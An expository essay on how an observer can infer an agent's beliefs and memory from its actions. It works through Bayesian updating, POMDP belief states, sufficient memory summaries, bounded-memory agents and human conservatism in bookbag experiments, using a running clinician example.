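# Inferring changing beliefs from actions, and whether an agent's memory must be a Bayesian posterior

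## How changing beliefs can be read from actions

To infer beliefs from actions, an observer works out what an agent took to be true at each moment from a record of what it had experienced and what it then did. The agent can be a person, an animal or a computer program. Psychologists use such inferences to study how people learn in laboratory tasks, and machine-learning researchers have tried them on hospital data. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) used records of people who registered for a transplant between 1995 and 2020 to study how the practice of matching donor livers to patients had changed. Because records don't contain the beliefs themselves, the observer needs a model of how the agent stores and revises what it has learned, and different models can yield different beliefs from the same behaviour.

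Suppose a clinician treats a series of patients for the same condition. The clinician knows that the old treatment works 55% of the time, but nobody knows the success rate of the new one. The clinician gives the new treatment to six patients; the first four recover and the last two do not. When a seventh patient arrives, what does the clinician believe about the new treatment, and how could an observer find out?

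### Memory, update and action

Three parts are enough to describe the clinician's behaviour. The memory state *m* is the summary of the history (everything the clinician has observed and done so far) that the clinician carries forward to the next patient. The update rule *U* turns the old memory and a new experience into the new memory. The action rule π turns the memory, together with the features *x* of the patient at hand, into a probability for each possible action *a*. With *y* for the outcome and *t* for the patient's place in the sequence:

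mₜ₊₁ = U(mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, yₜ)

aₜ ~ π(mₜ, xₜ)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes artificial agents in the same way, with an internal state, a state-update function and a "policy", the field's word for an action rule. In psychology, *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) likewise separates the rule by which people learn from the rule by which they decide.

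In this scheme, a belief is whatever the memory state implies about the world, to the extent that it guides action. The scheme does not specify what form the memory takes, so the clinician might keep a tally of recoveries and failures, or remember little beyond the last patient.

### Bayes' rule with counts

Bayes' rule supplies one possible update rule. The clinician starts with a prior, which is a spread of probability over the possible success rates θ of the new treatment, and revises it:

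p(θ | outcomes) ∝ p(outcomes | θ) × p(θ)

To get the posterior, we multiply the prior probability of each possible rate by the probability of the observed outcomes at that rate, then rescale the results so that they total one. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With that prior, four successes and two failures give a posterior proportional to θ⁴(1 − θ)².

For yes-or-no outcomes the arithmetic reduces to counting, as *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains. It uses beta distributions, a family of curves over the range 0 to 1, each defined by two positive numbers, S and F. The uniform prior has S = 1 and F = 1. Each success adds one to S, each failure adds one to F, and the mean is S/(S + F). After four successes and two failures in six patients, the clinician has moved from (1, 1) to (5, 3), with a mean of 5/8, or 0.625.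 This is 0.075 above the old treatment's 0.55. That difference is the perceived treatment effect, which is how much better the agent thinks acting (here, giving the new treatment) is than not acting in a given case.

The order of the outcomes does not affect the final estimate. If the two failures had come first, the estimate would have dropped to 0.25 and then climbed to the same 0.625. Order does not matter here because the clinician assumes a fixed success rate. If the clinician thought the rate drifted over the years, Bayes' rule itself would give the latest patients more weight.

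The pair of counts determines both the mean and how far a new outcome moves it. A clinician with counts of (50, 30) has the same estimate, 0.625, as the clinician with (5, 3). One further failure would lower the first clinician's estimate only to 0.617, but would lower the second's to 0.556.

### What the observer can see

The observer has a record of the patients, the choices and the outcomes, but not of the agent's memory. Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues (2010), in *Observing the Observer (I)*, describe the task as "an inference about an inference", in which the subject of an experiment infers the state of the world from evidence, and the experimenter infers what the subject concluded from the subject's behaviour.

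If the update rule involves no chance, and the observer knows both the rule and the starting memory, the observer can compute every later memory from the agent's experiences, without using its behaviour. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* does this for people who sampled cards from decks. It assumes that each person updated by Bayes' rule and computes their beliefs from the cards they saw. To predict which deck a person will sample next, the observer also needs an action rule.

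More often the observer does not know the agent's update rule or initial beliefs, and so uses the agent's actions as evidence of what it believes. This is why *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning (2026)* estimates beliefs from observations and actions together. The usual procedure is to model how beliefs lead to actions, then use that model to infer beliefs from the actions observed. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind (2025)*, for instance, specifies how an agent with given goals and beliefs would update and act. It then scores each candidate combination of goal and beliefs by how probable it makes the agent's actual actions.

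### Why noisy choices are informative

If the clinician always gave the treatment with the higher estimate, the six patients would be hard to explain. A clinician with a uniform prior starts with an estimate of 0.5 for the new treatment, below 0.55, and would never try it. Russo and colleagues show how such "greedy" agents can keep choosing an inferior option. In one of their examples, an agent faces three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. If the worst option succeeds on its first two tries, the agent stays with it because its estimates for the other two are still 0.5.

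A strict rule also serves the observer badly. It gives zero probability to any choice against the higher estimate, so a single slip by the clinician would rule out the correct belief. Modellers therefore usually assume a softmax rule, in which better-looking options are more likely but not certain:

P(choose k) = exp(βQₖ) / Σᵢ exp(βQᵢ)

Here Qₖ is the agent's estimate for option k, and β, the inverse temperature, sets how closely choices follow the estimates. Choices are completely random at β = 0, and the agent always picks the option with the highest estimate as β goes to infinity (Wilson and Collins). With two options, softmax becomes a logistic curve in the difference between the estimates, so for the clinician P(new) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(Q − 0.55))). *Inverse Online Learning* (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022) applies a curve of this kind to the perceived treatment effect. With β set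 to 20 for illustration, a Bayesian clinician would behave as follows.

| Outcomes so far | Counts (S, F) | Estimate | Chance of choosing the new treatment next |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1) | 0.500 | 27% |
| 1 success | (2, 1) | 0.667 | 91% |
| 2 successes | (3, 1) | 0.750 | 98% |
| 3 successes | (4, 1) | 0.800 | 99% |
| 4 successes | (5, 1) | 0.833 | over 99% |
| 4 successes, 1 failure | (5, 2) | 0.714 | 96% |
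| 4 successes, 2 failures | (5, 3) | 0.625 | 82% |

If the new treatment had failed in a clinician's first two patients, the clinician's belief in it would be 0.25, and they would choose it again only about once in 400 choices. The order of a given set of outcomes does not change the posterior, but it can affect whether the clinician keeps trying the treatment and sees more outcomes to learn from.

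The observer can compare two hypotheses about the clinician's estimate after the sixth patient. It could be the Bayesian 0.625, or it could be 0.475, which a clinician who dwelt on the last two failures might hold. The clinician would choose the old treatment with probability 18% under the first hypothesis and 82% under the second, so that choice favours 0.475 by about 4.5 to 1. Using the old treatment reveals nothing new about the new one, so a Bayesian's estimate for the new treatment does not change. If the other clinician's estimate does not change either, the observer can multiply the odds, and three such choices in a row favour 0.475 by about 90 to 1.

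Moderate noise even helps the observer, because the frequency of each choice then reflects how far the agent's estimate is from 0.55. Without noise, the choices show only which side of 0.55 the estimate is on. But β and the distance enter the formula only as a product, so the observer needs independent information about one of them.

Softmax is also an assumption about how the agent chooses. An agent using Thompson sampling, a 1933 method for allocating effort in clinical trials, draws a value from its posterior for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. With counts of (5, 3), a clinician using this rule would choose the new treatment 68% of the time, instead of 82% under softmax. An observer who assumed softmax with β at 20 would infer from the 68% that the clinician's estimate was 0.589, when it was 0.625. The error comes entirely from the assumed action rule, since the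 clinician's memory is the same in both cases.

*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) used simulations to test whether a method could infer an agent's rate of forgetting and current belief from its observations and noisy movements. Each agent looked at an object, walked down a corridor and had to turn towards a matching object at the end. At every step, each stored sighting of the object had a fixed chance of vanishing from memory, and the agent reasoned correctly from what was left. After 100 steps, the method's average error on the forgetting rate, which runs from 0 to 1, was below 0.01. For an agent with a true rate of 0.4, the evidence at first fitted 0.6 about as well, because the two rates can lead to similar actions. When the agents' choices were much noisier, the method was slower and ended with a larger error. Zhu and colleagues also made the task easier by giving the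 method the layout of the maze and the general form of the forgetting process, leaving only its rate unknown.

### Beliefs about the present and beliefs about the rules

The agents in that maze know how their world works and are unsure only of what lies at the end of the corridor. The usual model for such cases is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent acts on a changing world whose state it cannot see directly. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give a small example with four squares in a row. The third square is the goal and the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays put.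 The agent starts with a probability of one third on each ordinary square, moves east, and does not see the goal. From the second square it would probably have reached the goal, so that starting point now looks unlikely, and its belief over the four squares becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without the goal it is 0.10, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The update is Bayes' rule again:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

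The agent uses the known movement probabilities *T* to turn its old belief *b* into a predicted probability for each square. It then multiplies each prediction by the probability *O* of seeing what it saw in that square, and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

The clinician, by contrast, can see the patient but does not know a rule of the world, namely how often the treatment works. The standard model here is the contextual bandit, a repeated choice in which each case has its own features and the choice does not affect which cases come next. In each round the agent sees the features of a case, acts, and learns the outcome of the chosen action only. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making (2023)* points out that a bandit without features presupposes one treatment that is best for every patient, which is "clearly unreasonable". Once the clinician takes age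 or severity into account, the belief becomes an estimate for each kind of patient instead of a single number. The clinician could keep a separate tally for each of a few kinds, but with many features nearly every patient is new, so the memory has to generalise. Hüyük and colleagues, for example, represent beliefs about liver transplants as weights on eight features of the organ and the patient.

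Hüyük and colleagues call beliefs like the robot's "state beliefs" and beliefs like the clinician's "environment beliefs". They regard state beliefs as easier to infer, because the record contains all the observations and actions that shape them. In their own problem, the observer never sees the rewards from which the agent learns about its environment. The clinician example is easier, since the observer sees who recovered. The formal difference between the two kinds is small, because one can treat the unknown success rate as a part of the hidden state that never changes. Hüyük and colleagues write the contextual bandit as a POMDP in this way. In practice it still matters which kind an observer wants to infer, because an agent that knows the rules has nothing left to learn about them, even as its beliefs about the present change.

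### Whose uncertainty

A clinician whose counts are (5, 3) is quite unsure of the success rate, with a posterior standard deviation of about 0.16. An observer who knew the counts would have no uncertainty about the clinician's memory and could calculate exactly how unsure the clinician was. Conversely, after about 800 patients the clinician's standard deviation might be below 0.02, while an observer who had seen only one choice and no outcomes would know very little about the clinician's estimate.

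The clinician's uncertainty about the success rate is easy to confuse with the observer's uncertainty about the clinician's estimate, because both look like a spread around an estimated success rate. Daunizeau and colleagues give the example of an experimenter who reports the interval in which a subject believes some quantity lies. The experimenter does not know the exact centre of that interval and widens the reported interval to allow for this, so the subject appears less certain than they are. Daunizeau and colleagues accept this as a consequence of correct inference by the experimenter, and note that better measurements reduce the excess width. Suppose the observer's standard deviation about the clinician's estimate is 0.10. Pooling it with the clinician's own 0.16 gives about 0.19, and anyone who took 0.19 for the clinician's own uncertainty would expect the next outcome to change the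 clinician's mind more than it will.

### Does the memory have to be a posterior?

If the clinician's memory is the pair (5, 3), it amounts to a posterior, because the pair determines the whole distribution. The three-part description doesn't require memory to be a posterior, and the question of whether it must be one can mean three different things.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything in the history that matters for a given purpose, in this case earning reward. A posterior is therefore enough for an agent to act well, but it doesn't follow that the agent needs one. To pick the better-looking treatment for the seventh patient, the clinician only needs to know whether the estimate is above or below 0.55, and many cruder forms of memory would be enough for that.

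Whether an agent's memory is in fact a posterior depends on the agent, and only evidence about real people, animals and machines can settle the question. Chan and colleagues doubt that it is, because exact Bayesian updating becomes intractable in all but the simplest problems and people are known to simplify.

Whether an observer should assume that an agent's memory is a Bayesian posterior depends on how much data is available as well as on whether the assumption is true. Under this assumption, the observer has little to estimate beyond the prior and the noise in the agent's choices. Chan and colleagues propose using a neural network to learn the update rule from the record instead, which works best with abundant data and can otherwise overfit. With only forty recorded choices, the observer might do better to assume a Bayesian posterior even if it is only roughly right, but with forty thousand,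 that assumption could hide the bias the observer set out to find.

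## What an agent's memory must retain to act well

An agent's memory must retain enough information to guide its future choices as well as its present one. Control theorists showed decades ago that the posterior always does. Whether an agent needs anything like a posterior is a newer question, and the answer depends on the agent's task.

### Why the posterior is enough

In a POMDP, the agent knows the rules of its world but not the present state. A classical result shows that such an agent loses no expected reward if it remembers only the posterior *b* over hidden states. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) traces this result to Åström in 1965 and to Smallwood and Sondik in 1973, and Kaelbling and colleagues built on it in 1998.

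The belief update from the four-square example in the previous section explains why. It uses only the known rules, the old belief, the action and the observation. Before rescaling, the new values add up to the probability of that observation. For any action, the belief therefore determines the probability of each possible observation and the belief that would follow. It also determines the action's expected reward. Two agents with different histories but the same belief can expect the same reward from any given plan, so the same plan is best for both.

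Subramanian and colleagues generalise this argument. They define an information state as a summary of the history that, together with the chosen action, determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next summary. Any such summary is enough to plan optimally.

The posterior has both properties, but so do other summaries, so the posterior is sufficient but not necessary. One of the paper's examples is a machine whose wear is hidden until someone stops it for inspection. The operator needs to remember only the machine's condition after the last inspection, repair or replacement, and how long ago that was. Someone who knew the rate of wear could work out the posterior from those two facts, but the operator can learn a good maintenance policy without knowing the rate. In another example, the state is a number the agent can see, and a number and its negative lead to the same rewards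 and mirror-image changes. The agent needs to remember only the absolute value, so nobody could recover the sign from its memory.

### Successes minus failures

The clinician sometimes needs to remember only one number. Suppose the old treatment works half the time, and the clinician starts with a uniform prior over the new treatment's success rate and gives each patient whichever treatment is likelier to succeed. After *s* successes and *f* failures with the new treatment, its estimated success rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which is above one half exactly when *s* is greater than *f*. The clinician can therefore forget both counts and remember only *s* − *f*. This difference is 1 after one success and no failures, and also after 51 successes and 50 failures, but the posterior standard deviation is 0.24 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. An observer therefore could not recover the posterior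 from this clinician's memory.

The choice depends only on whether the difference is positive, but the memory must also hold enough information to be updated after each result. A clinician who remembered only that the new treatment was ahead could not tell whether it was still ahead after the next failure.

If the old treatment works 60% of the time, the difference between successes and failures is no longer enough to choose between the treatments. One success and no failures give an estimate of 0.667 for the new treatment, so it looks better. Three successes and two failures give 0.571, so the old one looks better, although the difference is 1 in both cases. The agent can instead keep a different single number, a score that adds 2 for each success and subtracts 3 for each failure. The new treatment looks better whenever the score is above 1.

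These scores also depend on the clinician considering only the present patient. Suppose the old treatment again works half the time and two patients remain. With no outcomes so far, the clinician could try the new treatment on the first patient and use it again only if it worked. That plan yields 1.083 expected recoveries, against 1 with the old treatment alone. After 50 successes and 50 failures, the same plan yields 1.002. If the new treatment first required training, with a drawback equivalent to losing 0.05 of a recovery, the clinician should train in the first situation but not in the second, even though the difference between successes and failures is zero in both. A clinician who plans ahead needs both counts to know how much there is still to learn.

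### Predictions in place of hidden states

A posterior over hidden states requires a list of those states. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed a memory that doesn't need such a list. It is based on tests, each of which pairs a sequence of actions with a sequence of observations. The prediction for a test is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A set of tests forms a predictive state representation if, at any point in the history, their predictions are enough to work out the prediction for every other test.

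Their example has five positions in a row. The "float" action moves the agent one step left or right at random, and the "reset" action sends it to the far right. The agent sees a 1 if it resets when it is already at the far right, and a 0 otherwise. After a reset, the chance that another reset will show a 1 depends on how many times the agent has floated since. The chance is 1 after no floats, 0.5 after one or two, and 0.375 after three or four, and it falls gradually towards 0.2. Remembering a fixed number of recent steps is not enough, because the last reset may have happened earlier. A posterior over the five positions is enough, but so are two predictions: the chance of seeing a 1 by resetting now, and the chance of seeing a 1 by floating once and then resetting. After one float both are 0.5, and after two floats they are 0.5 and 0.375, so the pair always shows which point in the sequence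 of probabilities the agent has reached.

The clinician's counts also translate into predictions. With counts of (5, 3), the chance that the next patient on the new treatment recovers is 0.625, and the chance that the next two both recover is 0.417. With counts of (50, 30), the first prediction is the same but the second is 0.394. The two predictions determine the counts, so a clinician could remember the predictions instead of the counts without losing any information.

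Littman and colleagues proved that, even if every other prediction must be a weighted sum of the stored ones, an agent never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP for the same world has hidden states. The float-and-reset world needs five tests under that restriction. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, cite a system that three predictions describe exactly but that no model with a finite number of hidden states can reproduce. Predictive states also suit an observer, who can check predictions about visible events without guessing which hidden states the agent has in mind.

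### Memories that are nearly sufficient

Few real memories will meet these conditions exactly. Subramanian and colleagues define an approximate information state as a summary that comes with its own model of the rewards and of how the summary changes. The model's expected reward must always be within ε of the true one. Its probabilities for the next summary must be within a distance δ of the true ones. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, state the resulting guarantee for an agent that plans with this model as though it were exact. Let κ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts for κ times as much. Compared with the best use of the full history, the agent's expected total reward falls short by at most:

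2/(1 − κ) × [ε + κ δ ρ]

Here ρ measures how much the planned future reward varies across memory states. If δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, ρ is half the range of that reward.

Small errors in a memory matter more the further ahead the agent has to plan. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and ε and δ are both 0.01, the agent can earn at most 10, so ρ is at most 5 and the loss is at most 1.1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same errors, the limit on the loss is 101. This is more than the 100 the agent could earn, so the limit guarantees nothing. The agent may still do well, since the formula describes the worst case.

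An agent can also learn such a summary from data. Sinha and Mahajan describe agents with recurrent networks (neural networks that carry a state from one step to the next) that were also trained to reduce ε and δ. The extra training significantly improved their performance in larger and more complicated grid worlds.

### What low regret requires

These results all show how well an agent can do with a given kind of memory. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, instead asks what memory an agent must have if it does well. In the proofs, the agent makes predictions by betting. At some point in its history, it faces a test, which consists of a sequence of actions and an event that may follow them. The agent bets for or against the event, the actions take place, and it wins if it bet correctly. Regret is how far the agent's chance of winning falls below the best achievable chance, as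 a fraction of that best chance.

Suppose the uniform prior is correct and a clinician with counts of (5, 3) can bet on whether the next patient given the new treatment will recover. Always betting on recovery wins 62.5% of the time. A clinician who bets against recovery one time in ten wins 60% of the time, so the regret is 1 − 0.60/0.625, or 4%.

In general, if the event has probability *p* and the agent makes the worse bet with probability *w*, then

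regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m), where m = |p − ½|

The margin *m* is the distance between the event's probability and 1/2. When the margin is at least γ, the probability of a wrong bet is at most the regret multiplied by (1 + 2γ)/(4γ). The same limit holds on average over many histories and tests. If the average regret over all bets is 2%, wrong bets with a margin of at least γ make up at most 2% × (1 + 2γ)/(4γ) of the total.

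| Margin γ | Probability of the likelier outcome | 4γ/(1 + 2γ) | Largest share of such wrong bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | at least 0.55 | 0.18 | 11% |
| 0.125 | at least 0.625 | 0.40 | 5% |
| 0.25 | at least 0.75 | 0.67 | 3% |
| 0.40 | at least 0.90 | 0.89 | 2.3% |

Bets close to a coin flip cost little when they go wrong, so low regret says little about how the agent handles them.

The result about memory follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose two histories leave the agent in the same memory state, but the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one and at most ½ − γ after the other. The agent must bet the same way after both, so its chances of choosing the worse bet in the two cases add up to one. Its average regret over the pair is therefore at least half of 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

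A clinician who remembers only the last outcome makes the same bet after six successes and a failure as after three failures, because both histories end in a failure. But the chance of recovery is 0.778 after the first history and 0.2 after the second. With γ at 0.25, the clinician's average regret is at least a third. If cases like this make up a tenth of an evaluation, the overall regret is at least 3.3%, so an agent with lower regret must have a memory that distinguishes at least some of these histories.

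This requirement covers only the distinctions that affect the agent's bets. For even bets on the next patient, the clinician needs to remember only the number of successes minus failures. The clinician needs a richer memory to bet, also at even odds, on whether the next two patients will both recover. The probability that both recover is 0.6 after two successes and no failures, and 0.36 after six successes and four failures. The difference is 2 in both cases, but the clinician should bet on both recovering in the first case and against it in the second. A clinician who never faces the second bet does not need the richer memory, and an observer who has seen only bets on the next patient cannot tell whether the clinician has it. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

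The theorems also do not specify the form of the memory. The memory must separate certain histories, but a long table listing the right bet for each history would meet that requirement as well as a posterior would. Researchers have found belief-like states inside some trained networks, but that empirical finding does not follow from the theorems.

### Recovering predictions from bets

Even perfect betting may not reveal what an agent predicts. Nayebi constructs two worlds in which a hidden coin has already landed. The chance of heads is, say, 60% in one world and 90% in the other, and all later observations show how the coin landed. The best even-odds bet is the same in both worlds for every possible test, so one cannot tell from the bets whether the agent's prediction is 0.6 or 0.9.

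Varying the odds solves this problem. In Nayebi's second set-up, the agent chooses between betting on the event and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance λ of winning. The observer repeats the choice at *K* evenly spaced values of λ and averages the agent's probabilities of betting on the event. With ten values from 0.05 to 0.95, a clinician whose estimate is 0.625 should prefer the event at the six values up to 0.55 and the ticket at the other four, for an average of 0.6. The method's average squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten values and an average regret of 0.5%, the typical error is at most about 0.11. With a single value, it could be as large as 0.5 even for a perfect agent.

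In the previous section, the old treatment's success rate of 0.55 acted as a single lottery ticket. An observer who saw the clinician choose against old treatments with many different success rates could infer the clinician's estimate much more precisely. Nayebi's guarantee, however, concerns the true probability and depends on the agent betting well. If a biased agent compares its own mistaken estimate with each λ, the average will be close to that estimate instead, which is what an observer of beliefs would want.

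Under stronger assumptions, the observer can also recover the update rule. The agent's predictions must change according to fixed linear formulas, and the observer must be able to offer bets after enough different histories. Nayebi suggests that this could work for short, repeatable tasks.

### Keeping only what changes the choice

A November 2026 paper asks how little an agent needs for one particular kind of decision. In Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, the agent chooses between two actions that move an object across a plane. The cost is the squared distance between where the object ends up and a goal *g*. Subtracting the expected cost of the second action from that of the first gives:

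Δ = k − 2 g · d

The vector *d* is the difference between the two average end points, and *k* is the difference between the two average squared distances from the origin. Since *d* has two coordinates, *d* and *k* make three numbers, which are enough to pick the better action for every goal in the plane. Meng and colleagues call these numbers a Hilbert state. The agent does not need to know which hidden states are possible or how likely they are.

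The number *k* matters because the average end points alone don't always determine which action is better. Suppose the first action always puts the object at (1, 0), while the second puts it at (0, 0) or (2, 0) with equal probability. Both have the same average end point, but *k* is −1, so the first action is better by 1 whatever the goal.

Meng and colleagues also work out when not knowing the hidden state makes the agent do worse. If one action is best in every state that remains possible, the uncertainty does no harm. Suppose instead that there are two possible states. The first action is better by 1 in one state, which has probability 0.7, and the second is better by 2 in the other, which has probability 0.3. The first action is the better choice, but its expected loss compared with knowing the state is 0.6. Better memory can't remove that loss, because the observations don't contain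 the missing information.

Three numbers are the minimum only for methods that calculate Δ exactly, as a product of one factor that depends on the history and another that depends on the goal. A method that only had to identify the better action might need fewer. The three numbers are also enough only for a single choice. In general, the agent cannot update them after the next observation from their current values alone, just as knowing that a treatment is ahead is not enough to tell whether it will still be ahead after another failure. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need to store more.

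### When exact beliefs are too costly

An agent that could use a posterior may be unable to compute one. Updating a belief over four squares is easy, but the number of hidden states doubles with each unknown yes-or-no feature, so twenty features give about a million states and thirty give about a billion. Sinha and Mahajan note that even approximate tracking of the posterior, which uses a sample of possible states instead of the full distribution, is hard to run on the small computers inside robots. Tracking the posterior also requires a model of the world, which a learning agent may not have.

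Finding the best plan is a separate difficulty. *Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (2023) cites proofs that planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists expect the hardest cases to take exponentially long. Learning an unknown POMDP is also intractable in the worst case. Many particular problems are much easier, so these results do not rule out that people or animals sometimes track a posterior, but they make it unlikely that any agent tracks one exactly in every problem it meets.

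An agent with too little memory may also do best by acting in ways that would make no sense for one with full recall. In an example from Sinha and Mahajan, an agent moves along a row of cells. In each cell, one action gives a reward of 1 and moves it forward, and the other gives a reward of -1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only the colour of its cell, which is not enough to determine which action is right. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that follows the correct list of actions earns 10, while the best fixed response to the colours earns about 4. In a second example, the agent sees and remembers nothing, and its best unchanging rule is to choose randomly between two actions, taking one of them with a probability of about 0.39. An agent with full recall never gains from randomising. An observer would be misled if they took the random choices as evidence that the agent's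 estimates for the two actions were nearly equal.

Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, worked out how well an agent can decide between two hypotheses with a fixed number of memory states. Suppose the new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time, with equal probability, and the clinician has five memory states in a row. An obvious rule is to move up one state after a success and down one after a failure, and to favour 60% when the memory is above the middle state and 40% when it is below. A clinician who follows this rule is wrong 27% of the time in the long run.

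The clinician can do better by being slow to leave the two end states. If only one in a hundred of the outcomes that point inwards moves the memory out of an end state, the memory spends nearly all its time at one end or the other. The odds that it is at the correct end are 1.5⁴ to 1, or about 5 to 1, so the clinician is wrong about 17% of the time. No fixed rule with five states can get the error rate below 16.5%, however many patients the clinician treats, whereas a clinician who kept full counts would eventually almost never be wrong.

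Andrea Wilson (2014), in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing*, studied agents of this kind who might have to act after any piece of evidence. Even when they follow the best rules for a limited memory, such agents can show confirmation bias, and two of them can disagree more after seeing the same evidence. A clinician with five memory states who ignores a failure after a run of successes may therefore be using those states as well as possible. Similarly, an update that looks biased under one model of the world can be Bayesian under another.

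## Whether people update by Bayes' rule

An agent can act well without keeping a posterior, so only experiments can show whether people keep one. In the simplest experiments, the experimenter tells people the prior and how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis, then asks them for a probability. Bayes' rule gives a single correct answer to compare with theirs.

### Bookbags and poker chips

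The classic test comes from Phillips and Edwards (1966), *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*. Edwards (1965), *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, describes an early version with five students at the University of Michigan. An experimenter picked a bag of 100 red and blue chips. The students knew that one colour made up 70 of the chips (60 in some rounds), but not which colour. The experimenter drew 20 chips, putting each one back, and after every draw the students restated the probabilities that the bag was mostly red or mostly blue. Each student worked through 24 sequences of 20 draws.

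If *p* is the share of the majority colour, and a sequence contains *s* chips of that colour and *f* of the other, the evidence favours the correct bag by

L = (p/(1 − p))^(s − f)

With a 60-40 bag, each chip of the majority colour multiplies the odds in favour of the correct bag by 1.5, and each chip of the other colour divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the two counts matters. One sequence had 14 chips of the majority colour and 6 of the other. With an even prior, the odds were 3 to 2 against the correct bag after five draws, about 5 to 1 in favour after ten, and about 26 to 1 in favour after all twenty, which is a probability of 96%.

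The students' answers moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Four of the five answered as though the 70-30 bags were somewhere between 50-50 and 56-44, and they treated the 60-40 bags almost the same way. Someone who took every bag for 55-45 would end the sequence above at 83%. They would also say 83% after the same lead of eight chips from a 70-30 bag, when the correct answer is 99.9%. Edwards reports estimates of 80% to 90% on problems with correct answers above 99.9%.

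If people know the right answer but dislike the ends of a percentage scale, that explains only a little of the shortfall. Edwards reports a second experiment that tested this, in which 15 students divided 100 washers between two pegs, stated odds aloud, or set a pointer on a logarithmic scale of odds. The three groups treated 70-30 bags as 55-45, 56-44 and 57-43 respectively. Phillips and Edwards also found that the shortfall was smaller when each chip was less informative, and that people learned more when they were paid for accuracy.

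### Weighing the evidence and the prior

An answer can be wrong because a person misuses the evidence or because they misuse the prior. Economists separate the two with a regression that David Grether introduced in 1980:

ln(posterior odds) = c × ln(likelihood ratio) + d × ln(prior odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. For an exact Bayesian, *c* and *d* are both 1. Conservatism means *c* is below 1, so the person responds too little to the evidence. If *c* is 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 16 to 1 counts as only 4 to 1. Base-rate neglect means *d* is below 1, so the person gives too little weight to what they knew beforehand. A person can show both at once.

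In a problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was green. The prior odds of green are 15 to 85 and the evidence favours green by 4 to 1, so the probability that the cab was green is 41%. Many people say 80%, which corresponds to *c* = 1 and *d* = 0. Someone who gives both the evidence and the prior half their proper weight (*c* = *d* = 0.5) would say 46%, which is close to the correct answer. A single good answer is therefore weak evidence of Bayesian updating, and experimenters have to vary the prior and the evidence separately.

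Pooled estimates from decades of bookbag experiments put both coefficients below 1.

| How people saw the evidence | Weight on evidence, c | Weight on prior, d |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sample at once | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Whole sample at once, paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| One draw after another | 0.53 | 0.88 |

Estimates of *c* vary widely around the averages. In studies that showed draws one after another, they ranged from 0.25 to 1.23. When the whole sample was a single draw, *c* averaged 0.70, or 0.86 with payment.

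For a biased agent, it also matters how the evidence is divided up. Someone who updates after each of two draws ends with

c ln L₂ + c d ln L₁ + d² ln(prior odds)

whereas someone who treats both draws as one sample ends with c(ln L₁ + ln L₂) + d ln(prior odds). The two agree if both coefficients are 1. If *d* is below 1, the first draw counts for less than the second, which is one way a recency bias can arise. In a 2003 experiment by Shu and Wu, people who saw ten signals one at a time reached different beliefs from people who saw the same signals in twos or fives. Exact updating would have given the same belief each time.

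### Proportions instead of differences

People also seem to summarise a sample in the wrong way. Kahneman and Tversky described two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked *a* and the other with one third. Different groups learned that a sample from one of the decks contained 4 *a*'s out of 6, 8 out of 12, or 40 out of 60. The correct probabilities for the first deck are 80%, 94% and 99.9999%, but the median answers were 68%, 70% and 70%. People appear to have used the proportion of *a*'s, which was the same in all three samples, instead of the difference between the number of *a*'s and the number of other cards, which determines the correct probability here.

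Griffin and Tversky later held the difference constant instead. With 60-40 odds on each draw, Bayes' rule gives the same answer, 77%, for 3 out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17. People gave less extreme answers for the larger samples. This suggests that the error arises at least partly in computing the posterior, because people who computed it correctly and merely shaded it towards 50% when reporting it would have given the same answer to all four problems.

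### Weak and strong signals

Nearly all of these experiments used fairly informative evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that none of the more than 500 earlier treatments in 21 papers used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time. Edwards had already noticed that people's estimates became too extreme when each item of evidence was barely informative.

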